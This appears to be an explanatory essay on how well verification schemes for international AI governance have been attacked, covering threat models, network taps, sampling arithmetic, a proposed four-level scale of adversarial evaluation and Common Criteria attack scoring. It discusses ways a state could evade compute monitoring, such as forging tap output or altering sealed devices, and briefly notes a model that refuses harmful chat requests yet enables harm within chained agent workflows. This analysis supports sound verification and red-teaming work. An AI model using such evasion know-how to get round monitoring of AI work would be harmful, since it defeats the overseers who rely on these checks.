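# How well have verification schemes for AI been attacked? Levels of adversarial evaluation, from no published analysis to independent red-teaming

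## What is a verification scheme, and what would an attack on it achieve?

A verification scheme is a set of devices, calculations and procedures that one party uses to check another party's claim. In arms control, the parties are usually states, and the claims concern missiles, warheads or nuclear material. Since about 2020, researchers have been designing verification schemes for artificial intelligence, so that a government or company can show a rival what its AI chips are doing without handing over its models, data or code. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, separates unilateral methods, such as satellite imagery and espionage, from cooperative ones, in which the state being checked takes part and tries to demonstrate its good conduct. Most proposals for AI are cooperative because satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what it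 computes. A cooperative scheme has to work even when the party being checked wants it to fail.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government in an open letter to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). According to the letter's text, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, no company or country wants to slow down alone because of competitive pressure, and the tools for slowing down together do not yet exist.

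In September the American and Chinese presidents agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, or how either would check the other. President Trump also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), so a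 treaty with inspections is unlikely soon. But people on both sides are working on what one would need. Five days after the meeting, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which examines how far the two countries could cooperate on such checks.

### Prover, verifier, claim and threat model

Suppose two rival states agree that a declared data centre, meaning one that its owner has reported to the other side, will run only AI models from an approved list. A model gets onto the list by passing an agreed set of safety tests. The state that owns the data centre is the prover. It claims to be following the rule, and it may be lying. The state that checks this claim is the verifier, and it may be using the check as cover for stealing secrets.

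The claim is the exact statement under test, for example "every model that ran in this building in November was on the list". *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from the hardware firm Amodo, gives other examples: that some chips did only inference (running a finished model) and no training, or that training followed agreed code and data. The wording matters a good deal because a tool that can tell inference from training may be useless for telling an approved model from a slightly altered one. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that totals, such as the amount of computation spent on training, reveal too little to check a rule like "only listed models may run". He wants evidence that identifies every pass of data through a model.

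The claim also does not cover a second, secret data centre, which a scheme can miss even if it checks declared uses perfectly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the checks that confirm declared uses of AI chips are what the owner reported from those that look for uses the owner never declared.

A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, knows, can access and can spend. In the example, the prover wants to run an unlisted model for months. It knows the scheme in detail because it helped negotiate it. It controls the building, the servers and the staff, and it has a state's budget. Cankaya assumes the worst case on both sides, in which a government works with all its domestic companies and has the best offensive hackers in the world. He also considers a prover that wants to run permitted models for forbidden purposes. This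 is subtler than running a forbidden model because the model matches the list and only the content of the work reveals the violation.

A scheme that withstands one attacker may not withstand another. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks confidential computing, a commercial technology built on protected areas inside chips, is probably good enough for checking ordinary commercial models. But its makers did not design it to withstand an attack by a great power, and he would not rely on it against a determined American or Chinese effort.

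### The main families of mechanism

| Mechanism | What it does |
|---|---|
| Network taps with recomputation | A device on the cable records fingerprints of the traffic, and trusted computers later rerun a sample of the work to see whether it gives the declared result. |
| Trusted execution environments (TEEs) | A protected area of a chip signs a statement, called an attestation, about the code that the chip is running. |
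| Power and other analog sensors | Meters measure electricity use or other physical signals, which should add up to the declared work. |
| Memory tests | The verifier demands prompt answers that depend on the contents of the chips' memory, leaving little room for an undeclared program. |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A mathematical proof shows that a computation gave the stated result and reveals nothing else about it. |
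| Chip location checks | A chip answers timed signals from known places, and the delay limits how far away it can be. |
| Seals | A tamper-evident closure shows whether anyone has opened a cabinet or replaced a device. |
| Inspectors | People examine the cabling and equipment and watch who comes and goes. |
| Whistleblowers | Staff who know of a violation report it through a protected channel. |

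Baker and colleagues think states could eventually stack several largely independent layers of this sort, though they add that many of the technologies have not yet been built or stress-tested. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today but probably could after about five years of serious effort.

In Cankaya's design, for example, a tap sits on each cable that carries requests and answers into and out of a group of servers. The tap converts the traffic into hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if even one bit of the traffic is altered and that cannot be reversed to recover the content. Both states receive the hashes, but the traffic itself never leaves the building. The prover must store the traffic or be able to reproduce it exactly, and must keep a manifest listing which stretch of traffic belongs to which job.

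Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the prover feeds the matching traffic into an isolated room of computers inside the facility, where each state has a machine that it trusts. Both machines check the traffic against the hashes, rerun the job on the declared model and compare the output with the record. They then screen the job against the rules, and a verdict leaves the room only if the two machines agree on it. Because the prover commits to its records before it learns which ones the verifier will pick, it cannot change them afterwards. Guards, sensors and random inspections are meant to stop anyone from routing traffic around the tap. If zero-knowledge proofs become practical for large models, they could replace the isolated room.

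### Evasion, leakage and false alarms

Evasion means that the prover breaks the rule without the scheme detecting it. In the design above, the prover would have to keep the forbidden work out of the record or get a false record past the check. Disabling the verifier's equipment would not work, because the verifier would notice the missing hashes. Cankaya points out that a cheat must instead make the equipment produce plausible false output, and that the forgery must also survive later audits, since the verifier can recheck old records with better software. A prover that succeeds gains more than the use of one forbidden model, because the verifier, reassured by clean reports, keeps restraining its own programme. The verifier is then arguably worse off than it would be without a scheme.

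The verifier could also attack the prover, by using the scheme to leak the prover's secrets. The verifier's devices sit inside a rival's most sensitive building, close to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), source code and customers' data. A malicious device might hide information in the timing of its signals or in small variations of the light it sends down a fibre, and an inspector might memorise something and leave with it. Cankaya proposes giving the prover a copy of everything the device transmits and passing the signal through the prover's own equipment, which strips out the timing. The verifier receives a copy back to confirm that nothing else has changed. Even then, a device that fails on purpose can convey one bit of information per failure, so the parties would need to agree on a limit to the number of failures.

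The verifier also has secrets to protect, as Harack notes. A test of whether a model knows about biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a prover who has seen the questions can prepare a model to pass. Leakage gives states a reason to refuse the scheme, even though it does not help anyone break the rule on approved models. Harack and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between transparency and security.

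False alarms are less dramatic but may be as damaging. A rerun that fails to match the record could be a sign of cheating, but it could also happen because a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory or the checking software mishandled an unusual case. The verifier can't tell which from the mismatch alone. If it treats every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if it dismisses them all, a cheater who is caught can blame a malfunction.

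The size of the problem depends on how often honest work fails the check. If one honest record in a thousand fails, an invented but not absurd figure, a verifier who checks 3,000 records in a law-abiding data centre should expect about three mismatches. If another one in a thousand records is a real violation, the verifier should expect about six. Chance will often obscure that difference in a single round, and the prover will have an innocent explanation for every mismatch. So a scheme needs a low rate of honest failures, measured in advance. It also needs the procedure Cankaya calls for, agreed in advance, for disclosing more and more evidence until the parties can attribute a mismatch to error or malice. An attacker who could raise the rate of innocent-looking faults would weaken the scheme even without hiding any violations.

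### The covert adversary

A verifier probably cannot stop a hostile state from ever running one forbidden job in its own building, but cryptographic theory suggests that the verifier can settle for a weaker goal. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2009) studied parties who want to compute something jointly without showing each other their inputs. Their field had mostly considered two kinds of attacker. A semi-honest attacker follows the rules but tries to learn more than he should from the messages he receives, while a malicious one may do anything. Protections against malicious attackers existed but were mostly too slow to use. Aumann and Lindell described a covert adversary, who falls between the two and cheats only if he expects to get away with it. They thought this a fair picture of business, politics and diplomacy, where getting caught damages a reputation.

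Their definition measures the risk of being caught with a deterrence factor ε, between 0 and 1. If an attacker's strategy would succeed in cheating with probability p, the honest parties detect it with probability at least ε × p. The factor multiplies p because an attacker who cheats in one run out of a hundred can be caught only in that run. The guarantee holds against any attacker with realistic computing power, including a fully malicious one. But whether a reasonable chance of detection is enough to stop an attacker depends on the attacker being covert, since one who cheats undetected may gain everything they wanted.

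The reduction in computation was large. In one of the protocols, one party sends several scrambled copies of a program, and the other opens all but one, chosen at random, to check that they were built correctly. Three copies, with a similar precaution for the inputs, give a deterrence factor of one half, and ten give about nine tenths. A rival protocol secure against malicious attackers needed a comparable multiplier of at least 680.

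Aumann and Lindell also insisted that a protocol must practically never accuse an honest party, because otherwise anyone it caught could blame an anomaly in the protocol. They considered the excuse that a computer had crashed, and replied that parties can save their state to disk before each message, so an honest one can restart and carry on. False alarms in a data centre pose the same problem, but the systems involved are much messier.

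Cankaya applies the idea to AI, arguing that cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from exposure exceeds the expected gain. Unlike an open enemy, who can attack repeatedly, a covert one must stay hidden every time, and the verifier needs to catch only one instance. Random samples can therefore replace a complete check, and several imperfect mechanisms can be worth having together.

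This gives only limited reassurance. A state that expects a few months of secret work to bring a decisive lead may accept a high risk of being caught, and one that plans to leave the agreement next month has little to lose from exposure. Cankaya points out that a state can also build a replica of the scheme and practise on it in private, where failures carry no penalty. It can then wait to attack the real scheme until it has a method that works reliably, although that method must still get past every layer at once.

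### The sampling arithmetic

If 0.1% of the month's records in the earlier example of a data centre with a list of approved models come from an unlisted model, the verifier can check 3,000 records at random. Each has a 99.9% chance of coming from an approved model, so the chance that all 3,000 do is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The verifier therefore has about a 95% chance of catching at least one violation. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. A sample of 3,000 is also small compared with the millions of workloads a day that Cankaya envisages screening automatically.

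This calculation assumes that the check recognises every violation it examines. If an attack leaves it able to recognise only 5% of them, a random record has a 0.005% chance of setting off an alarm, and the chance of detecting at least one violation falls to 1 − 0.99995^3000, or about 14%. In general, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − (1 − vr)^n, where v is the share of records that are violations, r is the share of sampled violations that the check recognises, and n is the number of records checked.

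| Share of sampled violations recognised | Chance of detection with 3,000 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | about 3,000 |
| 50% | 78% | about 6,000 |
| 20% | 45% | about 15,000 |
| 5% | 14% | about 60,000 |
| 1% | 3% | about 300,000 |

If the prover would lose five times as much from exposure as it stands to gain from cheating, a 95% chance of detection is enough to deter it. Lowering that chance to 14% makes cheating worthwhile on average. The verifier sees no difference in the scheme, since it still checks 3,000 records a month and still believes the 95% figure.

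More sampling helps up to a point. At 5% recognition, a year of monthly checks would bring the chance of at least one detection back up to about 83%. That figure assumes the check recognises a random 5% of violations, but a prover with a replica can find out which kinds the check still recognises and avoid them. This pushes r towards zero, and at zero no number of samples is enough. The verifier knows n from the sampling plan and can decide what v would be large enough to worry about, but it can learn r only from people who have seriously tried to fool the check.

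## What are the levels, and what puts a scheme at each?

To decide how far to rely on a verification scheme, a reader can first ask who has tried to break it and where they recorded the results. The answer places the scheme at the highest of four levels for which evidence exists: no published analysis, a published security argument, developer red-teaming or independent red-teaming. Red-teaming means playing the adversary, and the term comes from American war games in which blue teams fought red ones (CSET, 2025).

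We found no published scale that ranks schemes by who has attacked them, so this ordering is provisional. Two companies that build verification tools write of a ladder. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a complete system that outsiders have attacked in public as "one rung on the ladder", and Amodo writes of climbing a ladder of robustness and precision. Neither company sets out the other rungs. Participants in the CSET workshop acknowledged that red-teaming of AI models had no agreed best practice either, and the workshop summary calls for ways to compare how well different systems were red-teamed.

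### The four levels

| Level | What must exist | What a reader can check | What the reader takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No published analysis | Nothing beyond a description of the scheme or an assurance that it is secure | Whether the description makes sense | Everything about its security |
| Published security argument | A public document that names the claim, the threat model and the assumptions, and gives reasons why attacks fail | The reasoning, step by step | That the assumptions hold for the real equipment and the threat model leaves out nothing important |
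| Developer red-teaming | An attack on a working version by its designers or people they direct, and a public report of it | Which attacks they tried and, if they release their code and data, whether the results repeat | That they tried hard, reported everything and did not share the design's blind spots |
| Independent red-teaming | An attack planned and reported by people whom the developer neither directs nor can silence | The same, plus the terms on which the attackers worked | That the attackers had enough skill, time and access, and that the deployed version matches the tested one |

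Every scheme starts at the lowest level, with no published analysis, and a product can stay there long after it goes on sale. A brochure or patent may explain how a device works and call it tamper-proof, but it gives readers no analysis to check. The developer may well have analyzed the device carefully in private, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), which studies the use of electricity meters to detect undeclared AI work, is a good example of what a published security argument needs to contain. Its prover controls the machine's workload, number formats, clocks and idle states, while the verifier sees only the total power on an external meter. The paper assumes that nobody can forge the meter's readings and that the declared work really ran. It adds that a power meter cannot confirm the second assumption by itself and leaves that to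 other methods, such as recomputation. Because these assumptions are stated, a sceptical reader knows which claims to attack. Reaching this level doesn't require building anything, and the argument can conclude that a scheme is either weak or strong.

Developer red-teaming requires a documented attempt to beat the particular defence with an attack designed for it. Ordinary testing does not count. Engineers who show that their software can tell training from inference on a thousand honest jobs have measured its accuracy, but they have learned little about whether it would catch a prover who disguises one as the other. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) proposes questions for exercises on AI models that also suit verification schemes: what is being tested, which safeguards it already has, which threat model and weakness the exercise probes, and what would count as success. Without those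 answers, a claim of red-teaming could refer to a month's work by specialists or a single afternoon's effort.

Red-teaming is independent only if the attackers control both their plan and their report. That depends on their funding, contracts and access, as well as on who is named as the report's author. The arrangement Lucid Computing has described would meet this requirement if carried out. Lucid is fitting verification equipment to two servers with eight AI chips each at a government-funded research institute. The institute sets the test plan, which Lucid does not review in advance, and a protocol agreed before testing requires the results to be published, good or bad. So far Lucid has published the plan but no results, so its scheme is not yet at this level. A report from the institute would put it there, whether or not the institute's team got past the defences.

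A scheme can skip levels. If outsiders attack a device whose maker never published a security argument, the device goes straight to the highest level. Readers would still benefit from a statement of what the maker expected the device to withstand.

### Rules for grading

A grade applies to one version of a scheme, in one configuration, for one claim and one threat model. "The tap has passed independent red-teaming" is too vague to use. A usable grade would be "Independent red-teamers spent six weeks attacking version 1.2 of the tap, installed on the cable to the outside network. Acting as a covert state prover, they found no working attack on the claim that the tap's hashes cover all traffic on that cable."

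The version and configuration matter because small changes can invalidate a result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this configuration drift in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of AI companies. An AI model can behave differently after somebody enables a new tool or relaxes a filter, so an audit of last month's configuration may mislead this month. Similarly, earlier test results for a tap may no longer hold after a firmware update, even one that repairs a fault.

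A scheme also needs a new grade when the threat model changes. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) distinguishes three settings. In minimally adversarial settings, attackers spend little and are very anxious to avoid discovery. In covertly adversarial settings, they have a large budget and resemble Aumann and Lindell's covert adversary. In openly adversarial settings, they spend very heavily and do not mind being discovered. A seal that survived a test in the first setting has no grade for the other two.

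A level describes the evidence about a scheme, not how secure the scheme is. A scheme that outsiders have attacked and broken sits at the highest level even though it is unfit for use, so its level should always be reported with the result of the attack. A repaired scheme is a new version, and it has only the evidence that covers the repair, which at first is usually the developer's own.

The level also doesn't measure how good the test was. Suppose that one independent team has a 90% chance of finding a flaw if there is one, a second has a 10% chance, and neither ever reports a flaw that isn't there. If the first team finds nothing, the odds that a flaw exists fall by 90%. If the second finds nothing, they fall by only 10%. Both results put the scheme at the same level. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that the value of a test of an AI model depends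 on how well the procedure discriminates between the hypotheses, and that a high rate of successful attacks is no substitute. Its audit of eight evaluation suites found them adequate for harms that occur often but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

A system assembled from tested parts has not itself been tested. Brundage and colleagues describe a model that refuses harmful requests in a single chat but still enables harm inside a larger program that chains many actions. CSET raises the same concern about red-teaming a language model apart from the services that exchange data with it. In a verification scheme, the gaps between parts are especially suspect because each part's designers tend to assume that someone else is guarding those gaps.

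### Borderline cases

Some kinds of evidence don't clearly fit these rules. The rulings below depend on whether anybody attacked the thing in question and whether the reader can see the results.

A machine-checked proof counts as a security argument, however good it is. A computer has confirmed that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, which may justify more confidence than a half-hearted exercise by the developer. But nobody has attacked a device, and the device may not match the assumptions. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing how impurities were distributed in its silicon, without adding a component or changing the layout. A proof about the chip's intended logic would still have been valid even though the chip misbehaved.

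Sometimes outsiders cannot obtain the real equipment, so they build their own copy from the published description. An attack on the copy counts as independent red-teaming of the copy. A flaw in the published procedure also applies to the original, because any faithful version would share it. A flaw in the copy's code may be the outsiders' own mistake, so somebody has to reproduce it on the original before the original counts as broken. Finding no flaw in the copy is the weakest evidence about the original, because the outsiders never tested the developer's code or hardware.

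A paid audit can be independent, but a confidential one doesn't raise the scheme's public grade, because readers can't check it. CSET points out that companies have understandable reasons for keeping test details private, such as protecting trade secrets and not helping attackers. If the developer publishes its own summary with enough detail about the attacks and their results, the scheme reaches developer red-teaming at most, because the developer chose what to include. A verifier that gets the full report directly from the auditors may grade the scheme higher for its own purposes.

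In a bug bounty, a developer offers money to anyone who finds a flaw. The offer alone doesn't show that anyone has tried to attack the scheme. An unclaimed reward may mean that the scheme is strong, or that the reward was too small to interest anyone competent. A bounty raises the scheme's level only when participants publish what they tried. If the terms let the developer block publication, even a successful attack may never become public, and the participants don't count as independent.

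A classified government test is the hardest case to grade, because the attackers may be the best available but few people can read the results. The head of Amodo, writing as tomsmilton in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, argues that red-teaming these tools requires offensive and defensive skills at the level of a nation state. He acknowledges a commercial interest, but the point seems right given who the adversary is. The results may be the best evidence the testing government has, but a rival has only that government's word for them, and the government might have found a hole and kept it for later use. A secret test therefore raises the grade only for those who can read the report. Joint experiments between governments, which tomsmilton also recommends, could give the participants common evidence even if the public never saw it.

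### A network-tap scheme, graded part by part

Suppose a developer offers a scheme like Cankaya's, with taps on the cables, an isolated room for recomputation, and guards to stop anyone from bypassing the taps. The scheme and all the evidence in this table are invented.

| Part, and the claim about it | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing logic: every hash matches the traffic it stands for | A machine-checked proof, published with the code | Published security argument |
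| Tap, version 1: no traffic on the cable goes unrecorded | A university team attacked the device and published a method that worked | Independent red-teaming: broken |
| Tap, version 2: the same claim | The developer repaired the fault, tried the old attack and several new ones, and reported that all failed | Developer red-teaming: null result |
| Recomputation: an unlisted model cannot pass as a listed one | A published argument, and a null result from outsiders who attacked their own copy | Published security argument for the developer's version; independent red-teaming for the copy |
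| Isolated room: only the agreed verdict gets out | A design paper with a threat model | Published security argument |
| Guards, seals and cabling: no traffic bypasses the tap | A contractor's confidential audit | No published analysis |
| The whole scheme: only listed models ran in this building in November | A design paper that covers the complete system and states what it assumes about the guards | Published security argument |

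The developer could truthfully advertise that independent experts have tested its tap, even though they broke the version they tested and the one on sale is different. The row for guards and cabling is arguably more worrying, because version 2 could record every byte on its cable while data from forbidden work went out on another.

The grade for the whole scheme is based on evidence about the scheme as a whole, which here consists of one design paper. It isn't calculated by taking the average, lowest or highest of the other grades. The whole scheme would move to the highest level if independent attackers tried to run an unlisted model in a working installation, with the guards on duty, and published the outcome, even if nobody had studied the isolated room separately.

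Real design documents divide the problem in similar ways. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a tap for the links between a data centre and the outside world. It leaves recomputation, the screening of workloads for legal compliance and the physical monitoring of the buildings out of scope. It also notes that such a tap prevents the removal of results from secret work but does not directly prevent the work itself. Cankaya covers more of the system but treats its secure installation as out of scope, and he calls his threat model under-developed. He wants critics to attack the design on paper before anyone attacks it in the laboratory. Their criticism could improve the security argument considerably, but it would not count as red-teaming as the levels define it, because there would be no working version to attack.

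### Technology readiness levels

The best-known scale for rating technologies is NASA's set of nine technology readiness levels, which run from the observation of basic principles to a system proven in actual missions. They track how close a technology is to use, so a space probe can reach the top level by surviving radiation and cold, even if no one has studied its design for weaknesses to attack.

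*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI models after training on a four-point readiness scale. A mechanism is "currently deployable", the top rating, only if a major provider has the underlying commercial technology in production. It is "near-term" if the technology exists but needs two or three years of integration or scaling up, and it "requires R&D" if key components are missing and may take five to ten years to develop. "Speculative" mechanisms exist only as academic ideas. A second rater independently assessed seven of the twenty, agreed on five and was one point more cautious on the other two.

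Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms have technology in production, but Ansari rates none of them adequate against a highly capable state that operates the AI system and wants to cheat. His top rating covers only whether the technology is available. He assesses its assurance and resistance to attack separately, for different kinds of adversary. That second assessment is closer to what a verifier needs, but it is still a judgement about how a mechanism would fare, while a level of adversarial evaluation records whether anyone has tried to attack the mechanism.

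The companion hardware study, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), found that the mechanisms treaties need most, such as meters built into chips and proofs of how a model was trained, are still in research and development. This limits what attackers can test, since there may be no working device. A mechanism at this stage can still have a good security argument, and some cryptographic ideas have a proof long before they have a practical implementation.

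### The AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop the most capable AI models. An AAL indicates how much confidence an audit deserves, based on how long the auditors stay, how much they see and how much they accept on the company's word.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditors do | What could still escape them |
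|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some safety filters switched off on request, and limited internal information | Test for dangerous capabilities, do limited red-teaming and interview key staff | Any deliberate concealment, undisclosed systems, and capabilities that take skill to draw out |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to the inner workings of key systems, sample logs, records of computing use and safety documents | Repeat some of the company's own tests, red-team more extensively and check that the audited model is the deployed one | Hidden training runs, long-running concealment and sophisticated fraud |
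| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, detailed logs and training data, with authority to examine anything | Monitor models and computing use continuously, and review major decisions as the company makes them | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment, collusion between parties, and hardware altered before delivery |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; full access for several independently selected teams, with short-notice inspections | Verify hardware, take sample chips apart, offer bounties to whistleblowers and red-team the verification mechanisms themselves | Entirely new evasion techniques and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

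The authors recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier companies and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. They estimated, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits could cost several million dollars a year. AAL-1 was already achievable, and they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

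Of the four levels, AAL-4 is the most relevant to rival states. The paper describes it as "treaty-grade" and suggests that it may eventually be necessary for checking cooperation between the United States and China. It has to hold up against well-funded parties who exploit every opportunity to cheat. At AAL-3, auditors instead assume that their monitoring works as intended, and the paper concedes that a very sceptical party would not rely on such an audit when the stakes are very high.

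An AAL and a level of adversarial evaluation therefore measure different things, and a high grade on one does not imply a high grade on the other. A tap that independent attackers have tested thoroughly might be installed in the data centre of a company that has never been audited. Because only AAL-4 requires attacks on the verification mechanisms, a company could also pass an AAL-3 audit that relied on monitoring software nobody had ever tried to fool.

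## How is the strength of an attack measured?

Two students working for a weekend and a national laboratory with a year's funding could put a scheme at the same level, provided that both worked independently and published their findings. Security laboratories already use a points system to measure the difference in effort between such tests. It comes from the Common Criteria, an international framework under which laboratories test security products and governments recognise one another's certificates.

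### Attack potential

The points measure how hard an attack was to find and carry out, so a high total counts in favor of the device it defeated. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) calls the total "attack potential" and calculates it from five factors. These exclude motivation, because evaluators can seldom turn it into a probability of attack.

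| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time, to find the weakness and exploit it | Up to a day 0, up to a week 1, up to a fortnight 2, up to a month 4; then 3 more for each of the next three months (7, 10, 13) and 2 more for each of the two after that (15, 17); anything beyond half a year 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several distinct fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted (shared under a non-disclosure agreement) 3, sensitive (limited to certain teams at the developer) 7, critical (known to a few individuals) 11 |
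| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy (under a day and fewer than 10 samples) 1, moderate (under a month and fewer than 100 samples) 4, difficult (at least a month or at least 100 samples) 10, none: the attack does not count |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

These are the 2022 values. The international standard ISO/IEC 18045:2022 has the same content, according to Common Criteria's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025). A fourth edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), replaced the 2022 edition in May 2026 and made the annex on vulnerability assessment a formal part of the method instead of guidance. The values may have changed, so the fourth edition is the one to use for rating a real device now.

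The total falls into one of five bands, and the band limits the grade that a device can hold if the attack works on it. The grades run from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, where AVA stands for "vulnerability assessment" and VAN for "vulnerability analysis".

| Total for a working attack | Attack potential needed | Highest grade the device can still hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
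| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.5 |

For AVA_VAN.1, evaluators search public sources for known weaknesses. For AVA_VAN.2, they add an unstructured analysis, and for AVA_VAN.3, they also examine the design documents and investigate any possible weaknesses they notice. From AVA_VAN.3 upwards, they must also read conference papers and university theses. AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 require a search planned in advance. At every grade, the evaluators then try to break into the device using the abilities and resources assumed for an attacker at that grade. The device fails if a single attack below the threshold works, however many others it withstood, so its grade depends on the easiest working attack that anyone found.

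Evaluators testing a product for a low grade do not have to look for attacks that are hard to carry out. FMV, the Swedish defence agency that certifies products under the Common Criteria, notes that evaluators at AVA_VAN.2 would not consider attacks that require Moderate attack potential or higher.

### Scoring an attack on a sealed tap

Suppose a prover's engineers open the sealed case of a network tap, alter the electronics so that the tap skips some traffic, and close the case without leaving a mark that inspectors would recognise. The details below are invented.

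| Factor | What the attack took | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Ten weeks | 10 |
| Expertise | A specialist in seals and a specialist in chip hardware | 8 |
| Knowledge | Design documents that the two states share in confidence | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Forty taps ruined in practice, then one night with the installed one | 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised laboratory tools that anyone can buy | 4 |
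| Total | | 29 |

At 29 points the attack is Beyond High, so the tap could still earn the top grade, AVA_VAN.5. Common Criteria call a flaw like this a residual vulnerability, meaning a known weakness that the assumed attacker cannot exploit in the intended surroundings. That may be acceptable for a bank card, but it should not reassure a verifier whose opponent is a state, which can easily find two specialists and ten weeks.

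The total also depends on circumstances unrelated to the tap's construction. If the developer publishes the design, and the prover can buy any number of taps and work on the installed one unwatched, knowledge and opportunity both drop to 0. The same attack then scores 22, and the tap fails AVA_VAN.5. Under a treaty, the lower score is probably more accurate, because the knowledge and opportunity factors, worth up to 21 points between them, mostly describe obstacles to an outsider, while the prover helped to negotiate the design and owns the building. In one Common Criteria example, an attack that needs two weeks of undetected access to a device does not count at all because regular patrols prevent that access, but in a data centre the prover may employ the guards.

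The time and expertise an attack requires can also fall. If AI tools allowed one proficient engineer to do the whole job in a week, the original 29 points would fall to 15, and the highest grade the tap could receive would be AVA_VAN.3. Under the Common Criteria, freely distributed attack tools can substitute for expertise. A rating therefore needs a date, and one from before the latest AI models is somewhat suspect.

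A sealed tap has more in common with a smartcard than with most software, and smartcards have their own version of the method, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, explains that this version rates finding a flaw separately from exploiting it. A card needs 31 points to count as resistant to High attack potential. Separate ratings would be useful for treaties. In the example, most of the ten weeks and all forty ruined taps went into finding the attack. A state has to do that work only once and can then alter every other tap of the same model in a night.

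The numbers are rough. Common Criteria warn that they are "not mathematically proven" and that several weaknesses, each hard to exploit alone, may be easier to exploit together. In their worked example, an attacker guesses a short code from 5,026 possibilities at 60 tries an hour, which takes just under 42 hours on average. The text gives this attack 1 point, although the table seems to give it 2, one for the time and one for easy access. The difference doesn't affect the result in that example, but a single point could change the grade when a score is near the edge of a band.

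An AVA_VAN grade for a tap would also not cover a flaw in the hash function itself, because the analysis excludes weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. The method's designers did not have AI in mind, but the responsible standards committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2026), has started a project on applying attack potential to technology based on deep learning. That project could eventually help rate the software that screens recorded AI jobs.

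### RAND's attacker categories

Attack potential rates individual attacks. A 2024 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, instead classifies attackers by what they can bring to an operation. The report, *Securing AI Model Weights* by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, defines five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, for people trying to steal a trained model.

| Category | Who | Rough scale of one operation |
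|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
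| OC5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

The top band of the Common Criteria starts surprisingly low compared with these categories. Experts in two fields who work for six months with public information, standard equipment and unlimited access score 25, which is enough to reach it, and an OC3 group could manage that. Above that level, the scale barely distinguishes between attackers. Seven months and seven years both earn 19 points for time, and a thousand experts earn the same 8 points as a handful. An AVA_VAN.5 certificate is decent evidence that a product can resist criminals, but it doesn't measure resistance to OC5 attackers.

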